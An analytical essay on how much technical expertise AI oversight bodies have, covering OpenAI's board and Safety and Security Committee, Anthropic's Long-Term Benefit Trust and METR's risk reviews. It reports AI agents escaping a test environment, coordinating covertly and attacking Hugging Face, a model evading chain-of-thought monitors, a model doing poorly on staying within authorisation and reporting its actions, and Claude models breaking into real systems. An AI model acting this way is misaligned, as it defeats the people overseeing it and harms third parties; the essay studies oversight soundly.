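DeepMind Health's reviewers, the police committee and Meta's Oversight Board had few engineers, and none could stop a project. OpenAI has given more power to people with more technical knowledge. In 2023 its directors could dismiss the chief executive, and a committee of directors can now delay the release of a model. OpenAI publishes little about how these powers work in practice, so much of the evidence comes from court testimony and from people who fell out with the company.

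### What the 2023 board was not told

In 2023 OpenAI's board ran a nonprofit that controlled the business. At least half of the board's six members had technical backgrounds. Three were company executives, namely chief executive Sam Altman, chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and president Greg Brockman. Sutskever and Brockman had helped to build the company's models. Of the three outsiders, Adam D'Angelo had been Facebook's chief technology officer, Tasha McCauley was a robotics entrepreneur and Helen Toner worked on AI policy at Georgetown University.

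On November 17, 2023, Sutskever and the three outsiders dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. Toner gave examples in May 2024 on the podcast The TED AI Show. She said the board had learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter, and that Altman had not told the directors he owned OpenAI's startup fund. She said he had also given them inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, so they could not tell how well those processes worked.

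Bret Taylor, the new board's chair, replied that an outside law firm had reviewed the dismissal and found it was not based on concerns about product safety or security. He was disputing the old board's motives more than Toner's examples.

Keach Hagey describes a similar case in *The Optimist*, her 2025 biography of Altman. Altman told the board that a safety panel run jointly with Microsoft had approved three contested additions to GPT-4. Toner asked for proof and found approval for only one.

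All of these failures came from missing information. A director does not need to understand neural networks to know that the company has launched a product, and Toner, whose field was policy, found that approvals were missing by asking for evidence of them. Sutskever and Brockman, technical colleagues on the board, almost certainly knew that ChatGPT was coming, but by Toner's account the news did not reach the outside directors. A technical member who also works for the developer may know something the other members need to know without thinking to pass it on.

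These accounts probably understate the failures caused by directors' lack of technical skill. A director who learns of a launch from Twitter knows that she wasn't told about it, but she may never discover that she misread a safety test. Directors also have few chances to make that mistake if they seldom see test results.

The board lacked skill in explaining its decision, which had nothing to do with AI expertise, and gave staff and investors almost no reason for dismissing Altman. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, its largest investor, and Altman returned within five days. Of the four directors who had voted him out, only D'Angelo kept his seat. A board may be unable to carry through a step as drastic as dismissing a chief executive, whereas a company can easily survive a few weeks' delay to one model.

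### The committee's members and powers

OpenAI set up its Safety and Security Committee in 2024. Altman was initially a member but stepped down that year (O'Brien, 2025, *The professor leading OpenAI’s safety panel*). In September 2024, OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* announced that the committee would become an independent part of the board. Its chair was Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. The other members were D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led US Cyber Command; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony Corporation.

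Kolter has contributory expertise in machine learning. D'Angelo has general software expertise, and Nakasone's experience is more useful for judging whether spies could steal a model than for judging whether the model deceives its users. Seligman is nontechnical. On questions about how a model learns, Kolter was the obvious person for the others to defer to.

Under the 2024 terms, company leaders would brief the committee on safety tests before each major release. The committee would also receive regular reports and meet safety and security staff. Together with the full board, it could delay a release until the company had dealt with its concerns. It had already reviewed the criteria and test results for OpenAI's o1 model.

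The attorneys general of California and Delaware strengthened this position in October 2025, when OpenAI needed their consent to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must also pursue a stated public purpose. They obtained 20 concessions in return. Not For Private Gain (2026), a review by five campaigners who consider the restructuring a major loss for the public, examines each one.

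The committee now belongs to the nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, which still appoints the company's directors. The committee oversees safety and security both during a model's development and at its release. It can require the company to reduce a risk, and it can halt a release. On these matters, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and not shareholders' financial interests. If bank directors took risks before the 2008 crisis because they owed a duty to shareholders, this rule addresses the right problem.

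Kolter may not sit on the company's board, but he can attend all its meetings and see the information it receives about safety decisions. He told O'Brien that the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had, such as the ability to "request delays" until the company took certain precautions. The agreements use the stronger word "require". The contract that gives the committee its right of approval is not public, and Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI has never said which decisions count as "safety and security".

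In that interview, in November 2025, Kolter declined to say whether the committee had ever held up a model, because its proceedings were confidential. Six months later, testifying in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, he said that the committee had formally requested a delay twice. Many other times, he said, it had delayed a model by asking for more information before its final review. He said that nobody had pushed back.

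This testimony is the best public evidence that the committee can change what OpenAI does. The informal delays probably reveal more about expertise than the two formal ones, because someone had to notice that the evidence was incomplete. But the public does not know which models Kolter meant or what was wrong with them, and a delay could mean two days to finish a document or two months to repair a safeguard. The lack of pushback may mean that managers respect the committee, or that it has not yet asked for anything they badly wanted to refuse.

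### A failure between releases

OpenAI's most serious known safety failure happened during internal testing, when the company was not seeking approval for a release. On July 21, 2026, it disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers.

Not For Private Gain reconstructs the events from OpenAI's technical report, outside investigations and press coverage. About 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI meant to isolate from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an improvised channel. Around 700 of them took part in the attack. On June 27, OpenAI's security responders linked suspicious activity to the tests but advised that stopping them "was not required". On July 4, the agents crashed an internal server. The company patched it and resumed testing three days later. The software that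 normally checks the models' reasoning for signs of trouble was not running on these tests, and OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were behind the attack.

Any member of the committee could have asked why the monitoring was off. Kolter would probably have seen immediately why communication between supposedly isolated agents mattered. But employees made these decisions within days, and OpenAI has not disclosed whether anyone told the committee about the earlier escapes. The company has said the committee will oversee the investigation.

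More expertise on the committee would not have helped if its members heard about the problem only after the attack. But they could have set a rule in advance, such as requiring staff to stop any test whose agents reach the internet without permission and to tell the committee within a day. Nontechnical members can insist on such a rule, although they need technical colleagues to define what counts as an escape.

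### The release of GPT-6 Astra

GPT-6 Astra was the first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for handling dangerous capabilities. A model at this level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that after the Hugging Face attack, the company paused some training for two weeks, held back certain larger training runs for longer, and added safeguards against criminals and the model's own unauthorised actions. OpenAI announced on September 1 that these safeguards were sufficient and released the model two days later.

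Neither that announcement nor OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of the release, mentions the Safety and Security Committee. The committee had the power to halt the release and evidently did not use it. It may have examined the evidence closely and asked for changes, or it may only have listened to a briefing.

The published evidence shows what there was to ask about. OpenAI had built a test modelled on the Hugging Face incident, which gave a model very hard hacking tasks and watched whether it would attack the surrounding systems instead. The earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. A numerate panel member should want to know how many tests there were. If there were 100, for instance, Astra's true rate *p* could still be as high as about 3% at the usual 95% level of confidence:

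(1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 0.03

A machine-learning researcher would also ask whether Astra's training had included similar situations, since the model might have learned to behave well in that kind of test without becoming more trustworthy elsewhere. On September 9, six days after the release, OpenAI revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to explain how the test related to the model's training and to add that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. The committee may well have raised both points in private before the launch, but readers of the original card did not have the explanation.

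OpenAI also relied partly on monitoring Astra's chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts. OpenAI reported in its safety overview that this monitoring had become less dependable. Compared with GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra was better at controlling what it wrote and less likely to include anything incriminating, and it could sometimes evade the monitors when testers told it to. A lawyer could see from the overview alone that the company was depending on a safeguard that was getting weaker. OpenAI argued that Astra was also less inclined than its predecessor to break safety restrictions, but deciding how much the weaker safeguard matters takes technical knowledge.

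Outside testing soon complicated that argument. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute found that Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations at a higher rate than OpenAI's earlier models. The model often seemed to detect that it was in a simulation, which makes the result hard to interpret, but it also attacked targets it had described as real. If the committee saw only OpenAI's tests before the release, its evidence was more favourable than what the public had by the end of the month.

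One gap in OpenAI's rules could be found without any testing. The Preparedness Framework specified no safeguards for models at the Critical level, but promised that OpenAI would add them before any model reached that level. Not For Private Gain notes that OpenAI classified Astra as Critical without having done so. OpenAI announced in August that it would revise the framework, but by then it was already devising safeguards for a particular model it wanted to release. Anyone who had read the framework since April 2025 could have asked when OpenAI would add the missing safeguards. The question was within the committee's remit, because OpenAI had said in 2024 that the committee would approve its safety framework.

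### The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra

At the end of September OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said that the model had scored poorly on alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, says that it did worse than the previous version on two tests, one of staying within the limits of its authorisation and the other of reporting the actions it had taken.

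Jackson calls this a "seemingly unilateral" decision by the company and does not mention the committee. The published accounts credit OpenAI's internal testing, and there is no good reason to credit the committee instead. The news came out the day before OpenAI's annual developer conference, which suggests that the company's own staff can stop a model even when doing so is embarrassing.

The committee could still have influenced the decision without acting, if managers withdrew the model because they expected the committee to object. Outsiders could not tell whether managers had taken the committee into account.

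### Paul Christiano's appointment

On September 9, 2026, six days after the Astra release, the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the committee. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and did foundational work on reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training a model to produce answers that people rate highly. He later founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center and worked for the US government on testing advanced models.

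Christiano is a nonvoting observer on the company's board. This appears to satisfy another condition set by the attorneys general, that by late October 2026 a second director, in addition to Kolter, should sit only on the nonprofit's board. Not For Private Gain, written before the appointment, objected that the two directors OpenAI added in July joined both boards and run companies that are significant OpenAI customers.

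Christiano (2026) explains his decision to join in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*. He puts the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three years, but stresses that these are subjective estimates. He argues that AI could soon do AI research without human help. Better systems would then design still better ones, and six months of this might bring more progress in algorithms than roughly the past nine years. Developers also train AI agents to earn as much reward as they can, which he thinks could lead the agents to seek power and hide what they have done. He thinks recent incidents show that this danger is not just theoretical.

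Christiano does not believe the AI industry, including OpenAI, is on course to reduce this risk to an acceptable level. He joined because he thinks OpenAI could lower it substantially if it does what the situation requires. He says his decision neither endorses nor criticizes the company's safety practices.

If the four earlier members remain after Christiano joins, two of the five could do the research they are reviewing. The other three should find it easier not to defer to Kolter, because they can now listen to two specialists who may disagree. Christiano has also worked at OpenAI, so he is more likely than an outsider to notice when a briefing leaves something out.

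The same history gives him ties to the company and to one of its training methods, much as the best-informed members of drug committees often had ties to industry. Judging by his public statements, he seems unlikely to be too lenient. But a member who arrives convinced of the danger still has to find faults in particular claims, or other directors may give his objections less weight because they expect them.

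Christiano's appointment also limits his work at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government body that evaluates advanced models. He remains an adviser there but must now recuse himself from everything to do with OpenAI and from all model evaluations. People with his skills are scarce enough that appointing one to a panel can deprive another panel of their expertise.

### The letter from three dismissed researchers

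In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who had all worked on subjects the committee needs to understand. Korbak had helped identify why the chain of thought in Astra-type models was harder to monitor, and was the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face attack. Wang had helped lead the company's work on safety cases. Balesni had tested models for misalignment.

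OpenAI and the three researchers it fired disagree about the reason. The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) that, according to OpenAI, an investigation had found that the three broke company policies on sensitive information. OpenAI called this a "breach of trust" and said that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

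The following week the researchers wrote to the committee and two other OpenAI bodies. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny leaking a story to the press about less monitorable models. They say that Korbak tried to follow policies that the company was still inventing during the Hugging Face investigation. Balesni had been negotiating with other companies about keeping models monitorable, and understood that senior people at OpenAI supported this. Wang had permission to use an executive's email account for recruiting. She says she asked for the access to be removed when she no longer needed it, later opened a sensitive message by accident, and reported it within minutes.

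There is too little public evidence to decide between these accounts. OpenAI may have found something it cannot publish, and the researchers may sincerely believe they followed the rules at the time. The committee is better placed to find out because it can question both sides. Machine-learning expertise would help very little with this, since the useful skill is working out what a policy permitted on a particular date. Seligman has probably practised that more than Kolter or Christiano.

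The three dismissals could leave the committee less well informed even if OpenAI had good grounds for all of them. Korbak and colleagues write that their former colleagues have become afraid to speak and work as they used to. This is the impression of people who had just lost their jobs, not the result of a staff survey. But Barry Barish's nontechnical questioner got his best argument about the gravitational-wave detectors from a disaffected member of the project. A committee whose members know the field still needs such insiders, because they can report actual problems that the members would otherwise know only as possibilities.

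The letter also contains some evidence that concerns can reach the board directly. Balesni says he talked to board members about his negotiations while they were going on. However, under OpenAI's published policy on raising concerns, company teams such as Legal and Compliance handle reports of possible violations, and some issues may go to the board's Audit Committee. The policy does not obviously cover a worry about a test that was badly designed but broke no rule.

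The researchers asked OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. The committee could add a simpler protection by meeting safety staff regularly without managers present. Directors do not need technical training to arrange these meetings, but they may need it to understand what staff tell them.

### Assessors inside the company

On September 12, three days after Christiano's appointment, Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on November 16 and named four organisations.

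| Assessor | What it will examine | Scale or terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR, which has also reviewed Anthropic's claims about risk | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far | Sets its own priorities within that run |
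| Transluce | How well OpenAI's internal alignment tests detect problems such as deception | Six weeks on site from early December, unpaid |

This is a lot of skilled labour compared with earlier reviews. The six outsiders who reviewed DeepMind's safety case spent roughly 78 working days on it in total. Apollo's six people will spend about 520 working days if they work full time.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes how an assessor can escalate a disagreement with the company, for example about access or about what to remove from a report. The assessor first raises the matter with its contact person at OpenAI. It can then take the dispute to the company's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee and, if that is not enough, to the committee directly. Transluce does not say whether the committee's answer would bind the company.

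The committee will also receive Transluce's complete findings, which will give it something like the second analysis that FDA advisers get from the agency's staff. OpenAI can ask for confidential material to be removed from the public version, and the agreement forbids Transluce to publish anything about models that exist only inside the company. If Transluce finds a serious problem in an unreleased model, the public will therefore depend on the committee to recognise it and act. Christiano wrote that outsiders should judge AI developers by behaviour they can verify, but they will not be able to verify how the committee responds to such a problem.

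The assessors will know much less than employees do. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides on any request for more access, and Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. When employees who are not on an approved list contact Apollo, its assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which gives employees who want to report a problem quietly good reason not to try.

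OpenAI replied that embedded assessment has no established standards yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list. Korbak called the September promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to walk back. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that the programme does not meet Altman's pledge, but he thinks highly of the chosen organisations and doubts that anyone was forcing OpenAI to do this much.

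Some of the terms make the restrictions easier to see. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. But according to the terms Mowshowitz quotes, if OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats this right to explain the limits of its work as essential to the agreement. Transluce will similarly publish a record of what it requested and what OpenAI declined. A committee member with no technical training could read that record and ask OpenAI to justify each refusal.

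### Who reads the evidence for the committee

The committee has more influence than most panels in this field because of its members' expertise. They have delayed models, and managers know that Kolter or Christiano could recognize a weak explanation. Christiano's public warnings probably add to the committee's influence, since his resignation would embarrass the company.

The committee has less help than an FDA panel. Its members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the nonprofit employed anyone to help the members oversee the company, although it had hired several people to give away money. The 2025 agreements require the company to provide, free of charge, the personnel and resources the nonprofit reasonably needs. Borrowed staff would save the committee time, but they would be checking their own employer's claims.

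Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in the Musk trial that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and that the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization". He was explaining why the nonprofit has no safety researchers of its own, but this is an odd description of a body whose committee can halt a release. In 2025 Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, who later co-wrote the Not For Private Gain review, told O'Brien that he was "cautiously optimistic" about Kolter's committee, particularly if it could hire staff.

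Without staff, expert members can question only a small part of what they receive. OpenAI released Astra in early September and planned to release its successor in October. Two specialists with other jobs could not have rerun the important tests for both. They could have examined a few claims closely, where their expertise is most useful, and taken the company's word for the rest.

Their influence is therefore likely to be greatest over releases, when managers have to bring them evidence and wait for an answer, and weakest over training and internal testing, when employees may decide within hours whether to continue. The Hugging Face attack began during this internal work, which is also the subject of Christiano's main fear, that AI systems will soon improve one another faster than people can keep up.

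Some of this uncertainty would be easy to remove. The agreements require the company to publish an annual report on its progress towards the mission, and Not For Private Gain calls for the first one to reveal how the committee learned of each safety incident and how it responded. The most useful detail would be the date somebody first told Kolter that the agents were getting out. If that was before July 7, the committee had a chance to object when OpenAI restarted the tests, but no amount of expertise on the committee could have prevented the attack on Hugging Face if he was told only afterwards.

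## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust and outside technical review

OpenAI has put specialists on a committee that can halt a release, but at Anthropic, different groups have the formal power and the technical skill. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect most of its directors, but the trust's recent members are experts in health, security, law and economics. The nonprofit METR has staff who can test models and has reviewed Anthropic's risk claims several times, but it cannot delay a release.

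### What the trustees can do

Normally only shareholders can elect, remove or sue a company's directors, which gives directors a strong reason to put profit first. The design Anthropic set out for the Trust in 2023 gave the trustees a special class of shares that would let them elect one of the five directors at first and a majority within four years. The trustees have no financial stake in the company and must use their powers to make it balance profit against the interests of the people its work affects.

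The trustees advise Anthropic's directors and executives but do not approve models. Anthropic expects the directors to make the important decisions and the trustees to focus on long-range questions, such as whether executives have good reason to test a model carefully when a rival may launch first.

Morley, Berger and Simmerman, three lawyers who helped draft the arrangement, describe the trustees' access to information in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. The trustees get advance notice of certain decisions that could change the company substantially, and they can request any information or resources reasonably suited to the Trust's purpose. The company may refuse some requests, for example to protect customers' confidential information or to avoid effort far out of proportion to the benefit. Anthropic could use the customer exception much as Meta cited privacy law when it withheld the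 cross-check lists from its Oversight Board.

The trustees' right to ask for information is most useful when they know what to ask for. An early version of Anthropic's safety policy partly addressed the risk that they wouldn't know by promising them prompt safety test results and a quarterly report on any failures to carry out the policy.

### Who the trustees are

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, but they have to consult the directors and the chief executive first.

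Paul Christiano, one of the original five trustees, left in April 2024 to work for the US government and now sits on OpenAI's safety committee. Jason Matheny, head of the research organisation RAND, had left four months earlier to avoid a conflict with RAND's policy work. Kanika Bahl, who runs a development charity, and Zach Robinson, who runs the Centre for Effective Altruism, finished their terms in January 2026, according to Anthropic (2026).

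When Ben Bernanke joined later that year, Anthropic listed four trustees. Neil Buddy Shah, the chair and the only trustee remaining from 2023, came from the Clinton Health Access Initiative. Richard Fontaine heads a national security think tank and has worked at the State Department and the National Security Council. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar is a former justice of California's Supreme Court. Bernanke led the Federal Reserve from 2006 to 2014 and won a Nobel Prize in economics.

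Judging by these announcements, none of the four has technical experience in AI. Cuéllar comes closest, because he co-led California's working group on advanced AI models with the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, which may have given him some interactional expertise. Bernanke can follow a statistical argument. He also ran an agency that stations examiners inside large banks, an arrangement that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has cited as a precedent for placing outside evaluators in AI companies. Bernanke probably knows more than most machine-learning researchers about how such examiners stay independent.

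### Whether choosing directors takes technical skill

Hospital trustees can appoint good surgeons without being able to operate, and a similar argument supports a Trust of generalists, whose members have to judge character, independence and willingness to resist pressure. Sarah Kreps, a technology policy professor at Cornell, told Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, that the real test will come if the public benefit becomes costly. Another academic gave the example of Twitter's directors, who had little choice but to accept Elon Musk's high offer even if they thought he was the wrong owner. A public benefit corporation's directors have more freedom to refuse, and deciding whether to trust a buyer takes no knowledge of neural networks.

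Trustees who cannot interpret safety test results need to appoint at least one director who can. In October 2026 the directors they had elected were Reed Hastings, who co-founded Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former finance chief of Microsoft; and Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis. Narasimhan has some relevant experience, since Novartis regularly has to convince the FDA that its products are safe, but none of the three is an AI researcher. The director who best understands the safety evidence is probably Amodei, whose own company produced it.

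The trustees could also hire a technical adviser, but Anthropic's announcements do not mention one.

### Whether the Trust could act

According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous writer's analysis of the company's legal documents, the Trust fills four of the seven seats on Anthropic's board and shareholders fill the other three. Anthropic announced in April 2026 that directors appointed by the Trust had become a majority, but one of them, the software executive Jay Kreps, left in May. In early October one of the Trust's seats was still vacant. That left three Trust directors and three shareholder directors, with the chief executive breaking ties. The trustees could restore their majority by filling the seat.

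Critics had worried about the Trust's position long before this. Its governing agreement is not public. Morley and colleagues say that a large enough majority of shareholders can change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent, and that the required majority grows over time, but do not give the figure. Even if shareholders never use this power, trustees may avoid decisions that shareholders would hate.

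Anthropic's October 2026 filing to go public changed who could apply that pressure. A single share, which the seven founders hold through a company they own, carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything except the Trust's choice of directors, as Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. The founders lose this control once the number of them in that company has been below three for 90 days. The Trust's power has no end date, but an amendment can change it.

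Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, and that the Trust will run Anthropic only after enough founders leave. If so, the trustees are protected from impatient outside investors but depend on the people they are supposed to oversee. Investors may well become impatient, as The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) predicts that the company will spend its first years on the stock market asking them for patience.

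Mowshowitz also calls the Trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body, which fits its membership. It is harder to judge whether the trustees would be willing to confront the company. Anthropic's announcements describe them appointing directors and giving advice, but don't mention them objecting to anything. By contrast, Zico Kolter has testified that OpenAI's committee twice asked for a delay.

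### What METR had to work with

Anthropic argued in its *Risk Report*, published in August 2026, that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims that nobody had intended, a problem known as misalignment. Three METR researchers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), checked this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

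The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the report, which contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one, and they describe their review as "relatively lightweight". METR had more evidence for its earlier *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), when Anthropic supplied internal documents, answered written questions and let staff give interviews. The later review therefore covered more capable models with less evidence. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any passage but did neither, and METR changed no conclusions after hearing the company's comments.

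Five days before that review appeared, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) promised six METR staff company hardware, desks and nearly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. OpenAI embedded assessors under a similar arrangement a month later. The October reviewers had started work under the earlier, much more limited terms.

### Why METR agreed that the risk was low

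Anthropic's case rests on eight main claims. The first is that the models probably lack strong "covert capabilities", the skills they would need to do serious harm without anyone noticing. The next three concern whether the models are misaligned and how much harm that would cause. The two after that concern monitoring and other safeguards that should limit the damage. The last two are that Anthropic has considered the right threats and that nobody is likely to have deliberately made a model misaligned.

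Jurkovic and colleagues tested the argument by asking how much each kind of evidence could support. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". The examples missing from the public version made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose. They also doubted that Anthropic's methods would reveal it if the risk were higher.

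This disagreement matters even though both sides said "low". Suppose, with invented numbers, that a catastrophe requires a model that is able to cause one, is inclined to, and gets past the safeguards:

1% (able) × 10% (inclined) × 50% (gets past) = 0.05%

If a later model has a 50% chance of being able to cause the catastrophe and nothing else improves, the risk becomes fifty times as large:

50% × 10% × 50% = 2.5%

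The more capable model could have given the same 0.05% if the safeguards were so good that it had only a 1% chance of getting past them. A panel told only that an outside reviewer agreed with the company would not know which situation it was in. On METR's reading, the reassurance lasts only until Anthropic succeeds in making its models more capable.

### What a nontechnical panel could have found

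A careful lawyer could have come close to METR's main point by reading the public report. In it, Anthropic acknowledged that models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believed, and that their abilities might change suddenly as they grew. A lawyer who compared that admission with the first claim could have asked how strong the rest of the argument would be if the claim were wrong. METR had to know how alignment tests and monitoring fail in order to answer that the rest was too weak.

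The wording of the third claim also invites a question. Anthropic considers it "very unlikely" that a model has severe misalignment that affects its behaviour everywhere and that nobody has noticed. But each of the four supporting arguments makes this only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Several moderate pieces of evidence can add up to a strong conclusion if they are independent. For example, suppose one argument puts the odds of hidden misalignment at 1 to 4, and each of the other three makes it three times less likely:

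1:4 → 1:12 → 1:36 → 1:108, or a chance of about 0.9%

If those three arguments all depend on the same alignment tests, they should count as one argument. The odds are then 1 to 12, a probability of about 8%. A nontechnical member can ask how much the arguments overlap, but will probably need help assessing the answer.

METR's findings in its earlier reviews of Anthropic's reports range from clerical to highly technical. In March, METR (2026) doubted that Anthropic's alignment tests were sensitive enough, because models may behave better when they recognise a test and because the tests had missed some minor misbehaviour. In May, METR (2026) criticised a staff survey that Anthropic had used as evidence that its models could not automate research.

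| METR's finding | What a panel member would need to reach it |
|---|---|
| The survey summary counted one missing answer as a "no" | The original answers and some patience |
| The survey had too few respondents to show much | Basic statistics |
| Models may recognise alignment tests and behave better in them | Careful reading to raise the problem, technical skill to judge its size |
| Monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested | The withheld examples, and knowledge of what good monitoring catches |
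| Limited capability was the main reason for low risk | Technical judgment about what the models can do |

A reviewer can sometimes bring a problem to light just by asking for records. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real systems. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff assembling transcripts for METR in August came across a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. A panel of lawyers entitled to the same transcripts might have prompted the same discovery.

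### Who chooses and pays the reviewer

A panel can borrow expertise by relying on an outside specialist's judgment, as DeepMind Health's reviewers did when they used their own budget to hire a security company. Anthropic itself made the arrangement with METR and wrote the criteria for evaluators, which include holding no shares in the developer and not depending on it for money. The trustees may be able to request external reviews of risk reports, according to *The Filing*, a thesythesis.ai blog post about Anthropic's plans to go public.

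METR says it takes no funding from developers of advanced AI, but *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is still far from independent. METR accepts free use of the companies' models, which would otherwise cost a lot. It has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and it works in a building that also hosts some of those employees. It received $10 million through a RAND programme whose money came from Coefficient Giving, a funder backed mainly by investors in Anthropic. Gyges suspects that everyone involved expected the money to reach METR, but offers no proof. METR has only about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands.

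*Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) also reports that an Anthropic employee had recently moved to METR, and that a lead investigator of the Hugging Face attack is married to Christiano. METR's spokesperson said Christiano joined OpenAI's board after the investigation ended. AI companies reply that the field has always been small and that people who have worked in it are well suited to evaluating models.

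These ties would be a concern in a financial audit, but METR's reviews do not seem lenient. In May, METR wrote that it would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion if it had seen only the company's evidence. It accepted the conclusion because of its own later tests and because nobody had reported the model automating an important field of research.

However, METR agreed with Anthropic about the overall level of risk in all four of the 2026 reviews discussed here. A reviewer who wanted to be invited back might agree about the overall risk and criticise only the details. The fourth review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), is some evidence that METR was not doing this. With much deeper access, METR concluded in November that Anthropic's July models had plausibly crossed the company's own early-warning threshold for automated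 research, an unwelcome finding for a company about to sell shares.

Gyges's complaint that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access whenever it likes is harder to answer. The trustees could reduce this problem by appointing the reviewer themselves, using their right to request company resources. To withdraw access, Anthropic would then have to refuse its own Trust's request rather than quietly let a contract end.

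### Telling a good review from a weak one

Trustees who cannot check Anthropic's evidence may not be able to check METR's either, so using outside reviewers can leave them deferring to the reviewer instead of the developer. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) proposes that reviewers publish as much of their evidence and method as they can. Other scientists could then see which evaluators were competent, and companies would find it harder to hire overly friendly ones. Cotra, who worked on METR's Hugging Face investigation, accepts that her own organisation should have to prove itself this way.

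This ran into difficulty six weeks later, when METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared without most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic had removed it, saying that it could help other AI developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose which of them depended on missing material, but outside scientists could not check the reasoning.

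The trustees are better placed to see the full version. They do not work for a rival developer, so Anthropic's stated reason for the cuts gives it little excuse to withhold the missing material from them. But METR reports that much of this evidence could plausibly be read in several ways, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure what to conclude from it. Four generalists reading it alone might struggle as much as the mock jurors who heard about hepatomegalocytosis, so they would need their own adviser to go through it with them.

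The trustees could do some checks without a technical expert. METR published its reviews of both the original and revised versions of Anthropic's early 2026 reports, with an appendix on the differences, so readers can see whether METR softened a criticism after Anthropic responded. A panel should be suspicious of a reviewer who won't provide this kind of comparison or can't list what the company refused to show.

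A panel can also commission two reviews of the same report and compare them, a method that software engineers use to estimate how many faults their inspections have missed. Suppose one reviewer finds ten faults, the other finds eight, and four appear on both lists. The second reviewer found four of the first one's ten, or 40%, which suggests that the second reviewer's eight faults are about 40% of the total:

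8 ÷ 0.4 = 20 faults

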